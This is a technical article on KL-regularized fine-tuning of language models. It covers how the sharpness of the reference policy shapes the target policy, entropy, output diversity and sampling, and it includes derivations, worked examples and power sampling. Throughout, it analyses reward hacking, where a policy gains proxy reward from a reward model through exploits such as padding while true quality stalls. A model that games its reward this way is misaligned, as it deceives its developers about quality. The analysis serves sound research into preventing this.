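# How the sharpness of the reference policy affects KL-regularized fine-tuning and sampling

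## The reference policy, the KL penalty and what sharpness means

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers first train one to predict the next word in a large corpus, then usually fine-tune it so that its responses score well on some measure of quality. KL-regularized fine-tuning adds to this objective a penalty for drifting away from a fixed model, called the reference policy. "Policy" is a term from reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and reward. For a language model, it means the probability distribution over responses to a prompt. One reference policy may put nearly all its probability on a few stock responses while another spreads it over thousands, and the same penalty has different effects in the two cases.

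### Probabilities and rewards

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the software draws one, and that token joins the context for the next step. The probability of a whole response y = (y₁, …, y_T) to a prompt x is therefore a product:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · π(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.36. Real responses have hundreds of tokens, so any particular one is very improbable. Logarithms are easier to work with because they turn the product into a sum. When the prompt x is fixed, we can shorten π(y | x) to π(y).

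Pretraining raises the probability of the text in the corpus, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of example responses written by people or other models. Neither method grades the model's own attempts, as a reward r(y) does. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) describes the two usual sources of this reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and a separate network, the reward model, is trained to predict their choices. Its score is the reward. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the final answer with a known solution or run the program's tests. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the preference pairs, but it keeps the reference policy.

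### The objective

The training objective is

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward over responses drawn from the policy π under training. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets how much it counts. Written out, the divergence is an average log-ratio, again over responses drawn from π:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[log π(y) − log π_ref(y)]

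For a given probability after training, a response that was rarer under the reference gets a larger KL penalty. Suppose the reference produces a response once in 1,000 tries, and training raises that to one in two. The log-ratio is ln 500, about 6.2, so at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.62 units of reward each time the response appears. If the reference had already produced it one time in four, the penalty would subtract 0.07.

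The KL penalty is averaged over the tuned policy's own samples, so it penalizes the policy for putting probability where the reference puts little. A response that the policy has stopped producing adds nothing to the penalty. The policy that maximizes the objective exactly, called the target policy, is the reference with each probability multiplied by exp(r(y)/β) and then renormalized. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out, this kind of training therefore reweights responses that the starting model supports and cannot add ones that it rules out.

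The KL penalty is used mainly because the reward is a proxy. Training optimizes a proxy reward, such as a reward model's rating, which stands in for the true reward, such as whether the answer helped. Reward hacking means gaining proxy reward while true reward stalls or falls. For example, reward models often favour wordy answers, so a policy can raise its score by padding. The survey by Wang and colleagues also describes how a reward model becomes outdated as the policy changes, because the policy's responses look less and less like the reward model's training data, which came from an early version of the policy. The penalty keeps the policy near the reference, where the scores are more trustworthy.

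The use of the KL penalty has changed considerably. In *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, Lambert recounts that the first work to apply human-feedback training to language models fixed a target divergence and used a controller to raise or lower β to hit it. Later recipes went back to a small constant β. Many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, have no penalty. When Lambert and his collaborators trained an agent to work in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they settled on β = 0. Lambert thinks recipes have dropped the penalty because answer checkers are much harder to over-optimize than reward models. The theory of the reference policy therefore applies most directly to training on human preferences and to checker-based recipes that keep the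 penalty.

### Sharpness, entropy and coverage

A distribution is sharp when a few responses hold most of the probability. Entropy, −Σ π(y) log π(y), is the standard measure of how spread out it is. Exponentiating the entropy gives an effective number of choices, which is six for a fair die. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured this number per token for the Llama 2 and Llama 3 models and found that preference and instruction tuning cut it by a factor of two to five. At the start of a reply, it fell by as much as a factor of ten, from 12 to 1.2.

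One can also sharpen a distribution on purpose, by raising every probability to a power α and renormalizing. Take three possible responses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, which amount to about 2.5 effective choices. With α = 2 they become 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, or 1.8 effective choices; with α = ½ they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19, or 2.8. The quantity 1/α is the temperature. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, who apply such an exponent to the reference, give the extremes: as α grows without limit only the reference's most likely response survives, and at α = 0 the reference is uniform and has no influence. (The temperature setting on a commercial model acts on one token at a time, which is a different operation.)

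Coverage is how much probability the reference gives to good responses. If correct solutions to a problem have a combined probability of 1 in 100, a hundred samples will include at least one about 63% of the time, compared with about 1% of the time if the probability is 1 in 10,000. According to *Best-of-Tails* (2026), any method that searches among a reference's samples needs sufficient coverage. Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates its probability on one or a few responses even though others are as good. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 59% of the stories in one dataset generated by GPT-4 began with "Once upon a time".

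### Reference, initial policy and sampling policy

Three different distributions are often called "the model". The reference policy appears in the KL term and sets the target of training. The initial policy is the starting point of training, and it determines which responses are sampled early on and can therefore be rewarded. The sampling policy produces the responses that users receive after training.

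A single network often starts out in more than one of these roles. The generic procedure in the survey by Wang and colleagues initializes the trained policy and the reference from the same weights. But the policies in these roles can easily become different. ProRL, a method the survey also covers, periodically replaces the reference with a recent snapshot of the trained policy, because the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference would otherwise stall learning. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) observes that people rarely use a trained model as it is. They may lower the temperature or apply best-of-N, which draws N responses and returns the one with the highest proxy reward, and each such procedure turns the trained policy into a new sampling policy.

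A sharp initial policy can harm RL training independently of the KL penalty. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that lengthening SFT from 1 to 5.8 passes over the data lowered entropy before RL from 0.227 to 0.120 nats, and that the more heavily tuned models then suffered a worse entropy collapse during RL. The RL method used, GRPO, scores each response against others sampled for the same prompt, so the rewards provide no training signal when they are all the same. Using a flatter reference policy would not by itself change the responses sampled at the start of RL, so readers of an experiment that "sharpens the model" need to check which distributions it changed.

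### Where sharpness comes from

Some of this sharpness is already present after pretraining. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only." and then traced the favourite answers back through open models with a published checkpoint from each training stage. Among the half-dozen or so most common answers in each category, the base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56–68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. In the largest of these models, OLMo 3.1 32B, SFT did not change that share but gave the favourite more probability.

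How much each later stage adds is less settled. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measured how much 16 responses to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks, for two versions of OLMo 3 7B. The SFT data for the "Think" version came from two teacher models, while the "Instruct" version used broader data. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) asked models to draw from a stated distribution, such as 70% A and 30% B, and measured the distance between that distribution and the models' outputs, where 0 is a perfect match.

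| Study | Model and measure | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh | OLMo 3.1 32B, entropy of one-word answers (bits) | 3.19 | 1.35 | 1.15 | 1.09 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Think, diversity as % of base | 100 | 38 | 34 | 38 |
| Karouzos and colleagues | OLMo 3 7B Instruct, diversity as % of base | 100 | 62 | 39 | 34 |
| Jang and colleagues | OLMo-2, distance from requested distribution | 0.236 | 0.321 | 0.411 | 0.442 |

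SFT accounts for the largest share of the lost diversity in the first three rows, but the data matter as much as the method. Instruct's SFT started from the already narrowed Think checkpoint and recovered a median of 40% of the lost diversity, probably because its data came from a wider range of sources. Preference training also reduces diversity, partly because human raters tend to prefer typical-sounding text. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy and diversity fall steadily during RL, but the Think model regained a little diversity at that stage, and models that Karouzos and colleagues traced straight from the base to RL, without SFT or DPO, kept 93% of the base's diversity. A reference taken after SFT and DPO is therefore likely to be much sharper than its base model.

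### Too narrow, and sometimes too spread out

The narrowness shows in everyday prompts. In Parikh's census, "oak" made up 95% of the models' answers to the tree question, while 31% of people name it first. When asked to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46% of the time. The models were more concentrated than people in 18 of 20 categories, though the comparison is loose because the human figures come from American undergraduates around 2004 who were listing as many examples as they could. Parikh's results combine many models, but Jang and colleagues found that a single model, GPT-4o, returned 42 in 78% of calls when asked for a random integer from 1 to 100.

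Tuned models can be too spread out as well as too sharp. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared four small tuned models with human populations using a collision ratio, which is the probability that two independent responses from the model coincide, divided by the same probability for people. A ratio of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as the human population. On three large opinion surveys, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where structural similarity between programs replaced exact coincidence, both Gemma models were again too narrow, but both Qwen models were too varied, with ratios down to 0.74. One of the Qwen models, Qwen3.5-4B, had been too narrow on the surveys. Further SFT on enough human data moved the medians toward 1 from both sides, and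 on the surveys about 3,000 examples brought them within 10% of 1.

In the code comparison, the human programs were all accepted solutions, while the models' programs only had to parse, so some of the models' extra variety may be mistakes. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found a similar problem within individual next-token distributions across 14 models. The distributions put too much probability on a few valid tokens and had a long tail that mixed valid and invalid ones, so raising the temperature moves much of the freed probability to invalid tokens. A distribution can therefore be too concentrated on its most likely tokens and still put too much probability on invalid ones in its tail, which a single entropy figure will not show.

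Some lost diversity is harmless because it comes from wrong answers disappearing. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from narrowing among correct answers. When they counted only correct responses, 83% of the fall in diversity remained on a test of following formatting instructions, and 38% remained on a set of short programming problems.

The KL penalty depends on a response only through its probabilities under the two policies. Suppose the reference produces each of two responses once in 10,000 tries. One is a padded answer that happens to fool the reward model, and the other is a correct proof by an unusual route. If they earn the same proxy reward, the objective treats them identically. Sharpening the reference with α = 2 doubles the negative log-probability of each, less a constant common to all responses, so the penalty on the exploit and the proof rises by the same amount.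 Whether sharpening trades coverage for protection against reward hacking depends on whether exploits are rarer under the reference than the good answers worth keeping, and on how much reward each earns.

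## The target policy when the reference is sharpened or flattened

When the reference enters with an exponent α, the target policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is the sum of π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ordinary KL-regularized training is the case α = 1. We can use this formula to work out how sharpening affects the odds between any two responses, the average quality and the entropy.

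### Deriving the standard optimum

Take α = 1 and a fixed prompt with a finite set of possible responses. Written as sums, the objective is

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

and the probabilities π(y) must add up to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) enforces that constraint with a Lagrange multiplier, a constant λ that multiplies Σ π(y) − 1. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

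r(y) − β · (log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) + λ = 0

Since β and λ are the same for every response, r(y) − β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] must be as well. If it were higher for one response, shifting a little probability to that response would raise the objective. Solving for π(y) gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + constant, and exponentiating gives π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)/Z. At β = 0.5, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e², about 7.4.

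A different route shows that this optimum is unique and measures how far any other policy falls short of it. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, expands the KL divergence between an arbitrary policy π and the target π*. Because log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z, the expansion rearranges to

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

Because β · log Z does not depend on π, maximizing the objective is the same as minimizing KL(π ‖ π*). This divergence is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only maximizer, and any other policy scores below the maximum by β times its divergence from π*. When a network cannot represent π* exactly, the optimum is the representable policy with the smallest KL(π ‖ π*).

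### The reference as a prior

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret the same formula as Bayes' rule in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis accounts for the evidence, and then renormalizes. In the target policy, the reference is the prior, exp(r(y)/β) acts as the likelihood, and π* is the posterior. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) proves the same equivalence for an agent's whole trajectory through a task.

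The KL coefficient then sets how strongly the reward counts as evidence. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes fine-tuning with a strong penalty as a modest update of the pretrained model, and fine-tuning with a very weak one as treating the reward almost as absolute truth. An exponent α = 2 counts the prior twice, as if a second, independent source had reported the same probabilities. This makes sense if the reference's confidence is good information about which responses deserve it. After SFT and preference training, some of that confidence comes from narrow training data, and counting the prior twice narrows the policy further.

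The Bayesian view usefully separates the choice of a target from the problem of approximating it. A fine-tuned model can perform poorly because the target was wrong or because training did not reach it. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account does not explain why, in one set of human-feedback experiments, average reward grew almost linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and that it gives little guidance on setting β. It also does not specify which α to use.

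### Adding the exponent

In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues arrive at the general formula by adding the reference's own log-probability to the reward. Their β is the reciprocal of the KL coefficient, so in the notation used here the objective is

E[r(y) + β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The standard result holds for any reward, so it applies to r(y) + β(α − 1) · log π_ref(y). Dividing the added term by β and exponentiating gives π_ref(y)^(α−1). Multiplying this by the π_ref(y) already in the formula gives π_ref(y)^α, so the target policy is π_ref(y)^α · exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

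The same objective also describes training with a sharpened reference and an unchanged reward. Let C be the sum of π_ref(y)^α over all responses, so that π_ref^α/C is the sharpened reference. Then

β · KL(π ‖ π_ref^α/C) = β · KL(π ‖ π_ref) − β(α − 1) · E[log π_ref(y)] + β · log C

and the last term is a constant. So sharpening the reference amounts to paying a bonus for likely responses, and flattening it amounts to charging for them. With α = 2 and β = 0.1, a response ten times rarer than another under the reference forgoes 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23 points of reward. The bonus scales with β. Halving β at a fixed α halves the bonus, although the exponent on the reference stays the same.

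KL-regularized training can sharpen the reference without an external reward. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) sets the reward equal to log π_ref(y) and keeps the ordinary KL penalty. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref raised to the power 1 + 1/β, so β = 1/3 gives an exponent of 4. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie, 2026) combines a task reward and a reference raised to a power in one training framework, with pure reward maximization and pure sharpening as special cases.

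A flattened reference can be derived from a KL penalty with two references. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) considers a penalty that averages the divergences from several references, with weights that add up to 1. The exact optimum replaces the single reference with the weighted geometric mean of the references. If one of two references is the uniform distribution, with weight 1 − α, its equal probabilities cancel on renormalizing, leaving π_ref^α. Flattening the reference with α = 0.7 is therefore equivalent to using a penalty that puts 70% of the weight on divergence from the original reference and 30% on divergence from uniform. This construction cannot produce an α above 1, which would require a negative weight on the uniform reference.

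The objective can also be split into a reward term, an entropy bonus and a likelihood bonus:

E[r(y)] + β · H(π) + αβ · E[log π_ref(y)]

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy under training. In the standard objective the two bonuses have the same weight, β. An α other than 1 separates them, an idea that the training method Soft Preference Learning also uses.

### The extremes

When **α = 0**, the reference drops out and the target is proportional to exp(r(y)/β) over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 strings of 100 tokens, and almost all of them are gibberish. A reward model's training data includes almost nothing like them, and any gibberish that it happened to score highly would be as likely under the target as sensible text with the same reward. A negative α would favour responses that the reference makes unlikely.

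As **α → ∞** with β fixed, the target policy concentrates on the reference's most likely response, even if that response has the lowest reward. The proof by Tomihari and Sato covers the case without a reward. If we divide every probability by the largest one, the ratios below 1 go to 0 when raised to the power α, while the largest stays at 1. A bounded reward multiplies each term by a fixed factor, which can't reverse this, but if several responses tie for most likely, the reward determines how the probability is split among them.

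The most likely response may be a bad one. Each additional token multiplies a response's probability by at most 1, so very likely responses tend to be short. Mittal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to maximize likelihood under the original model with no KL penalty, an objective whose optimum is the single most likely response. By the end of training, the model's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark was 19.6%, compared with 60.0% in a variant that left the end-of-response token out of the likelihood. An extremely sharp reference can also cause numerical problems. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that, for Gaussian control policies, the KL divergence goes to infinity as the reference's variance goes to zero and can become large enough to cause arithmetic overflow.

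**β → ∞.** The reward's influence vanishes and the target becomes the powered reference, π_ref^α/C. At α = 1 it is the reference itself.

As β → 0, the target concentrates on the responses with the highest reward. If several tie, they share the probability in proportion to π_ref^α. When the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, Dymetman shows that the limit at α = 1 is the reference restricted to correct answers, with their relative odds unchanged. Sharpening widens those odds. If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 4% and 1%, their odds in the limit are 4 to 1 at α = 1 and 16 to 1 at α = 2.

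Setting β to exactly 0 is different from approaching 0. Without the penalty, every distribution over correct answers earns the same average reward, even one that always gives the same answer. A small positive β breaks this tie in principle, and the resulting target preserves diversity, but the trained policy may still lose it because real networks cannot match the ideal limit exactly. Dymetman illustrates this with five responses, three of them valid. One candidate policy gives a valid response 93% of the time and closely follows the ideal proportions. Another does so 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. These numbers imply that the objective ranks the concentrated policy higher once β falls below about 0.064.

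### The odds between two responses

The constant Z is impossible to compute for a real language model, but it cancels when one compares two responses:

log[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = α · log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + (r₁ − r₂)/β

Each unit of α adds one more copy of the reference's log-odds, while the reward's contribution stays put. Suppose y₁ is the likelier response under the reference and y₂ has the higher reward. The two are equally likely under the target when

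α = (r₂ − r₁) / (β · log[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)])

The response that is likelier under the reference leads when α is above this value, and the one with the higher reward leads when α is below it. If one response is both likelier and better rewarded, there is no tie at any positive α, and sharpening extends its lead. This matters for exploits that a model already produces often. For example, if a reward model overrates padding and the reference pads most of its answers, sharpening makes padding even more common.

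### Four responses

To illustrate the formula, suppose a prompt has four possible responses: a usual good answer, an unusual good answer, a poor answer, and an exploit, which is worthless but gets a high score from the reward model. Their reference probabilities are 0.60, 0.05, 0.34 and 0.01, and their proxy rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 3. The true reward is 1 for either good answer and 0 otherwise, and β = 1.

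At α = 1 the unnormalized weights are 0.60 × e = 1.631, 0.05 × e = 0.136, 0.34 × 1 = 0.340 and 0.01 × e³ = 0.201. They add up to 2.308, so the exploit's share is 0.201/2.308, or 8.7%. The same steps with other exponents give:

| α | Usual good | Unusual good | Poor | Exploit | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 10.2% | 3.8% | 75.7% | 2.48 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
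| 0.5 | 39.7% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 37.9% | 1.65 | 0.51 | 1.23 |
| 1 | 70.7% | 5.9% | 14.7% | 8.7% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 0.18% | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.39 |

Going from α = 1 to α = 2 divides the exploit's share by 48 and the unusual good answer's share by almost 10. Proxy reward falls while true reward rises, the opposite of reward hacking. However, the unusual good answer nearly disappears. This doesn't lower mean true reward, because the usual answer is just as good, but a user who wanted several different solutions would notice the loss.

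The tie formula gives the α at which two answers swap rank. The reference makes the usual answer 60 times as likely as the exploit, and the exploit earns 2 more points, so they tie at α = 2/ln 60, about 0.49. The unusual good answer is only 5 times as likely as the exploit under the reference, so those two tie at α = 2/ln 5, about 1.24. At the ordinary setting of α = 1, the exploit is more common than the unusual good answer. Sharpening past α ≈ 1.24 reverses that order, but by then both are rare.

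Flattening the reference raises the unusual answer's share to a peak of only about 12%, near α = 0.3. With further flattening, the share declines because the exploit grows faster and displaces it.

The example favors sharpening because the exploit is five times rarer under the reference than the unusual good answer. If their reference probabilities were equal, the exploit would be e² times as common as the unusual good answer at every α.

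### When sharpening raises true reward

With thousands of responses, there are too many pairwise odds to track, so it is more useful to look at how the mean of a quantity f(y) under the target changes with α. Here f(y) can be any quantity that depends on the response, such as its true reward or its length.

Differentiating log π*(y) = α · log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z with respect to α gives log π_ref(y) − d(log Z)/dα. The second term works out to the mean of log π_ref under the target. Therefore

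dπ*(y)/dα = π*(y) · (log π_ref(y) − E[log π_ref])

A response gains probability if its log-probability under the reference is above the target's current average, and loses it otherwise. Multiplying by f(y) and summing over responses gives

dE[f]/dα = Cov(f, log π_ref)

with the covariance taken under the target policy. Tomihari and Sato prove this identity for the case without an outside reward. The factor exp(r(y)/β) does not contain α, so the proof carries over unchanged.

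When f is the true reward, sharpening raises its average if the responses more likely under the reference are also better, and lowers it if they are worse. In the four-response example, the covariance at α = 1 is +0.30, so a small increase in α raises the average true reward at a rate of 0.30 per unit of α. The average log-probability at α = 1 corresponds to a reference probability of about 0.33, which is the threshold between gaining and losing share as α increases. The poor answer has a reference probability of 0.34, almost equal to this threshold, so its share rises until about α = 1 and then falls.

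Swapping two reference probabilities, so that the poor answer has 0.60 and the usual good answer 0.34, changes the mean true reward to 0.44 at α = 0.5, 0.57 at α = 1 and 0.47 at α = 2. At α = 2, sharpening still cuts the exploit's share to 0.3%, but the policy gives the poor answer 53% of the time. The identity holds for each prompt separately, so the same α can help on questions the reference usually gets right and hurt on those it usually gets wrong.

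Tomihari and Sato tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. Approximate sampling from the powered distribution with α = 4 and no external reward raised accuracy from 50.8% to 71.4%. They also constructed rewards whose correlation with the model's log-likelihood ranged from positive to negative, and the gain from sharpening grew roughly in line with the covariance. As a control, they sharpened a network with random weights. Its average log-likelihood per token rose from −13.4 to −12.4, but its accuracy stayed at zero. The 20-point gain therefore reflects what the trained model had already learned about which solutions are correct, and sharpening should help less on tasks where the model is confidently wrong.

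### How entropy responds

Entropy is the mean of −log π*(y), and α affects both the distribution that one averages over and the quantity inside the average. The change in log π*(y) itself averages to zero, because the probabilities always add up to 1. That leaves

dH/dα = −Cov(log π*, log π_ref) = −α · Var(log π_ref) − Cov(r, log π_ref)/β

The variance term always lowers entropy when α is positive. The effect of the covariance term depends on the reward. If the reward favours responses that the reference already makes likely, the covariance term lowers entropy further. If the reward favours unlikely responses, sharpening counteracts the reward, and entropy can rise.

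In the example, this happens when α is below about 0.5. At α = 0, the exploit has three quarters of the probability and entropy is 0.80 nats. Sharpening to α = 0.5 moves probability from the exploit to the other responses, so entropy rises to 1.23. Past that point, the reference's most likely response begins to dominate and entropy falls, to 0.91 at α = 1 and 0.39 at α = 2. Low entropy alone does not show whether a policy has collapsed onto the reference's most likely response or the highest-reward response.

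The same covariance appears in studies of how entropy changes between training steps. A language model computes probabilities from scores called logits, and *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that a small update changes entropy by roughly −Cov(log π, change in logits). Raising α slightly is equivalent to adding a multiple of log π_ref to the logits of whole responses rather than single actions. *No Free Lunch* (2025) applies the relation to whole responses and concludes that rewarding a model for its own likelihood lowers entropy at each update.

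Actual training follows these formulas only loosely. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared entropy changes with the covariance terms across several training runs and found generally small rank correlations, probably because the theory assumes plain gradient descent and the runs used a different optimizer. The formula for dH/dα is exact for the target policy, but the entropy of a partly trained model can change differently.

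### Three ways to adjust the target

A developer who finds too many exploits, or too little variety, can change α or change β. It is also possible to leave both alone and temper the finished policy, which means raising π* itself to a power κ and renormalizing. Since

π*(y)^κ ∝ π_ref(y)^(κα) · exp(κ · r(y)/β)

tempering scales both exponents together. Starting from α = 1 and β = 1 in the four-response example, the table compares doubling α, doubling β, and tempering with κ = 2.

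| Change | Exponent on reference | Weight on reward (1/β) | Usual good | Unusual good | Poor | Exploit | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 70.7% | 5.9% | 14.7% | 8.7% | 0.77 |
| α = 2 | 2 | 1 | 88.7% | 0.6% | 10.5% | 0.18% | 0.89 |
| β = 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 67.9% | 5.7% | 23.3% | 3.1% | 0.74 |
| κ = 2 | 2 | 2 | 93.8% | 0.7% | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.94 |

Doubling β cuts the exploit's share by almost two thirds and barely changes the share of the unusual good answer. When only β changes, two responses with equal rewards always keep their reference odds, here 12 to 1. The drawback is that the poor answer gains share, because the reward now does less to suppress it. Raising β also can't take the exploit below 1%, its share in the reference, because it has the highest proxy reward. Lowering it further requires a higher α.

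The mean of any function f likewise changes with 1/β at the rate Cov(f, r). *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to find where reward hacking begins in a sampling method that chooses among a fixed number of candidates with probabilities proportional to exp(r/β). Mean true reward stops rising when the covariance between true reward and the proxy reaches zero. In the four-response example at α = 1, this happens at β ≈ 1.06, where mean true reward reaches its maximum of 0.77. At α = 2, the maximum rises to 0.95 and occurs at β ≈ 0.47, because the exploit starts with a lower relative probability and the reward can be given more weight before the exploit lowers mean true reward. A sharper reference and a stronger reward can therefore complement each other, if it is acceptable for the unusual good answer to be rare.

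Tempering preserves the ranking of responses, and κ > 1 gives the most likely response a larger share of the probability. Entropy changes with κ at the rate −κ · Var(log π*), which is never positive, so increasing κ never raises entropy, though sharpening the reference can. In the table, the most likely response under the target is a good one, so tempering gives the highest true reward of the four rows. If α were 0.4, below the tie at 0.49, the exploit would be the most likely response and tempering would concentrate the policy on it.

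Wang and colleagues analyse a similar case, in which several models' predictions on a yes-or-no question are combined in a weighted sum of log-probabilities. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive factor does not change which answer scores highest, so a system that always returns the highest-scoring answer stays as accurate as before. A system that samples its answers approaches that accuracy only as the factor grows. Tempering can therefore make sampling less random, but it cannot correct a bad balance between reference and reward.

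Tomihari and Sato came close to tempering a finished policy. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on samples from its own powered distribution, with α = 4, and then lowered the resulting model's temperature to 0.25. Accuracy on MATH-500 went from 64.3% to 72.2%. They applied the temperature to each token separately, so the result only approximates raising the probabilities of whole responses to a power.

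## Sharpening whole responses versus lowering the token temperature

The exponent α in the target policy applies to complete responses, while the temperature setting applies to single tokens. At temperature τ, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/τ, renormalizes, draws a token and repeats this at the next position. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proves that sampling at temperature 1/α does not produce π_ref^α.

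### Where the two operations part

Suppose a response's first token is X with probability 0.6 and Y with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow X, and only one can follow Y. The four complete responses then have probabilities 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4.

Sharpening whole responses with α = 2 squares their probabilities to 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.16. These add up to 0.28, so the Y response gets 0.16/0.28, or 57%. A token temperature of 0.5 squares the first-token probabilities to 0.36 and 0.16, so Y gets 0.16/0.52, or 31%. The gap widens with more sharpening. At α = 4, Y gets 84% from whole-response sharpening and 16% from the matching temperature of 0.25. In the limit, whole-response sharpening always returns the Y response, which is the most likely response, while token temperature always starts with X, the most likely first token.

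Whole-response sharpening adds up the powers of all the responses that begin with a token, while token temperature takes the power of their sum. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, write the next-token probability under π_ref^α as

p(token) ∝ π_ref(token | text so far)^α · ζ(token)

where ζ is the sum, over every possible continuation after that token, of the continuation's probability raised to the power α. Token temperature leaves ζ out. In the example, ζ is 1 for Y and 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3 for X, so the weights are 0.16 and 0.36/3 = 0.12, which gives 57% again. With n equally likely continuations, ζ is n^(1−α). Tomihari and Sato prove the general rule: a token loses odds, relative to token temperature, in proportion to how spread out its continuations are.

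Sharpening helps when the spread in a model's responses reflects uncertainty about the answer. In a toy problem by Ji and colleagues, a model asked for 2 + 2 guesses 60% of the time and plans first 40% of the time. It is right 55% of the time when it guesses and 95% of the time when it plans. Their numbers imply an accuracy of 71% for ordinary sampling, 74% at a token temperature of 0.25, and 86% when whole responses are sampled in proportion to π_ref^α with α = 4.

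But a response can also have many possible continuations because there are many good ways to say the same thing. If X begins a correct explanation with three possible wordings and Y is a stock reply, squaring moves probability from the explanation to the stock reply. Whole-response sharpening applies to exact wordings, so an idea that the reference expresses in many ways can end up less probable than an initially less common idea with one fixed wording.

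The same distinction arises inside a KL penalty. Dividing the reference's logits by a temperature below 1 gives a token-sharpened reference. Getting π_ref^α instead requires multiplying the log-probability of the whole response by α, as the likelihood bonus in the previous section does.

### Power sampling

Nobody can add up π_ref(y)^α over all possible responses, so the available samplers are approximate. Karan and Du use Metropolis–Hastings, a Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) method that keeps revising a draft. Their procedure, called power sampling, works as follows:

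1. Extend the draft by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position in the draft and regenerate everything after it.
3. Accept the new draft y′ in place of the old draft y with probability min(1, A), where A = [π_ref(y′)^α · q(y | y′)] / [π_ref(y)^α · q(y′ | y)] and q is the probability of proposing one draft from the other.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then add the next block.

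The unknown normalizing constant cancels in A. With enough revisions, the drafts follow π_ref^α exactly, but ten revisions per block is a compromise. Even then, the method generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling at the average response length of 679 tokens.

With α = 4, power sampling raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH500 benchmark from 49.6% to 74.8%, close to the result of RL training. Lowering the token temperature to 0.25 reached 69.0%, so sharpening whole responses added about 6 of the 25 points. The added gain was larger for Phi-3.5-mini on the HumanEval programming test, about 15 points, with 58.5% for low temperature and 73.2% for power sampling. On MATH500, this amount of sharpening did not measurably reduce coverage, the chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts, below the base model's.

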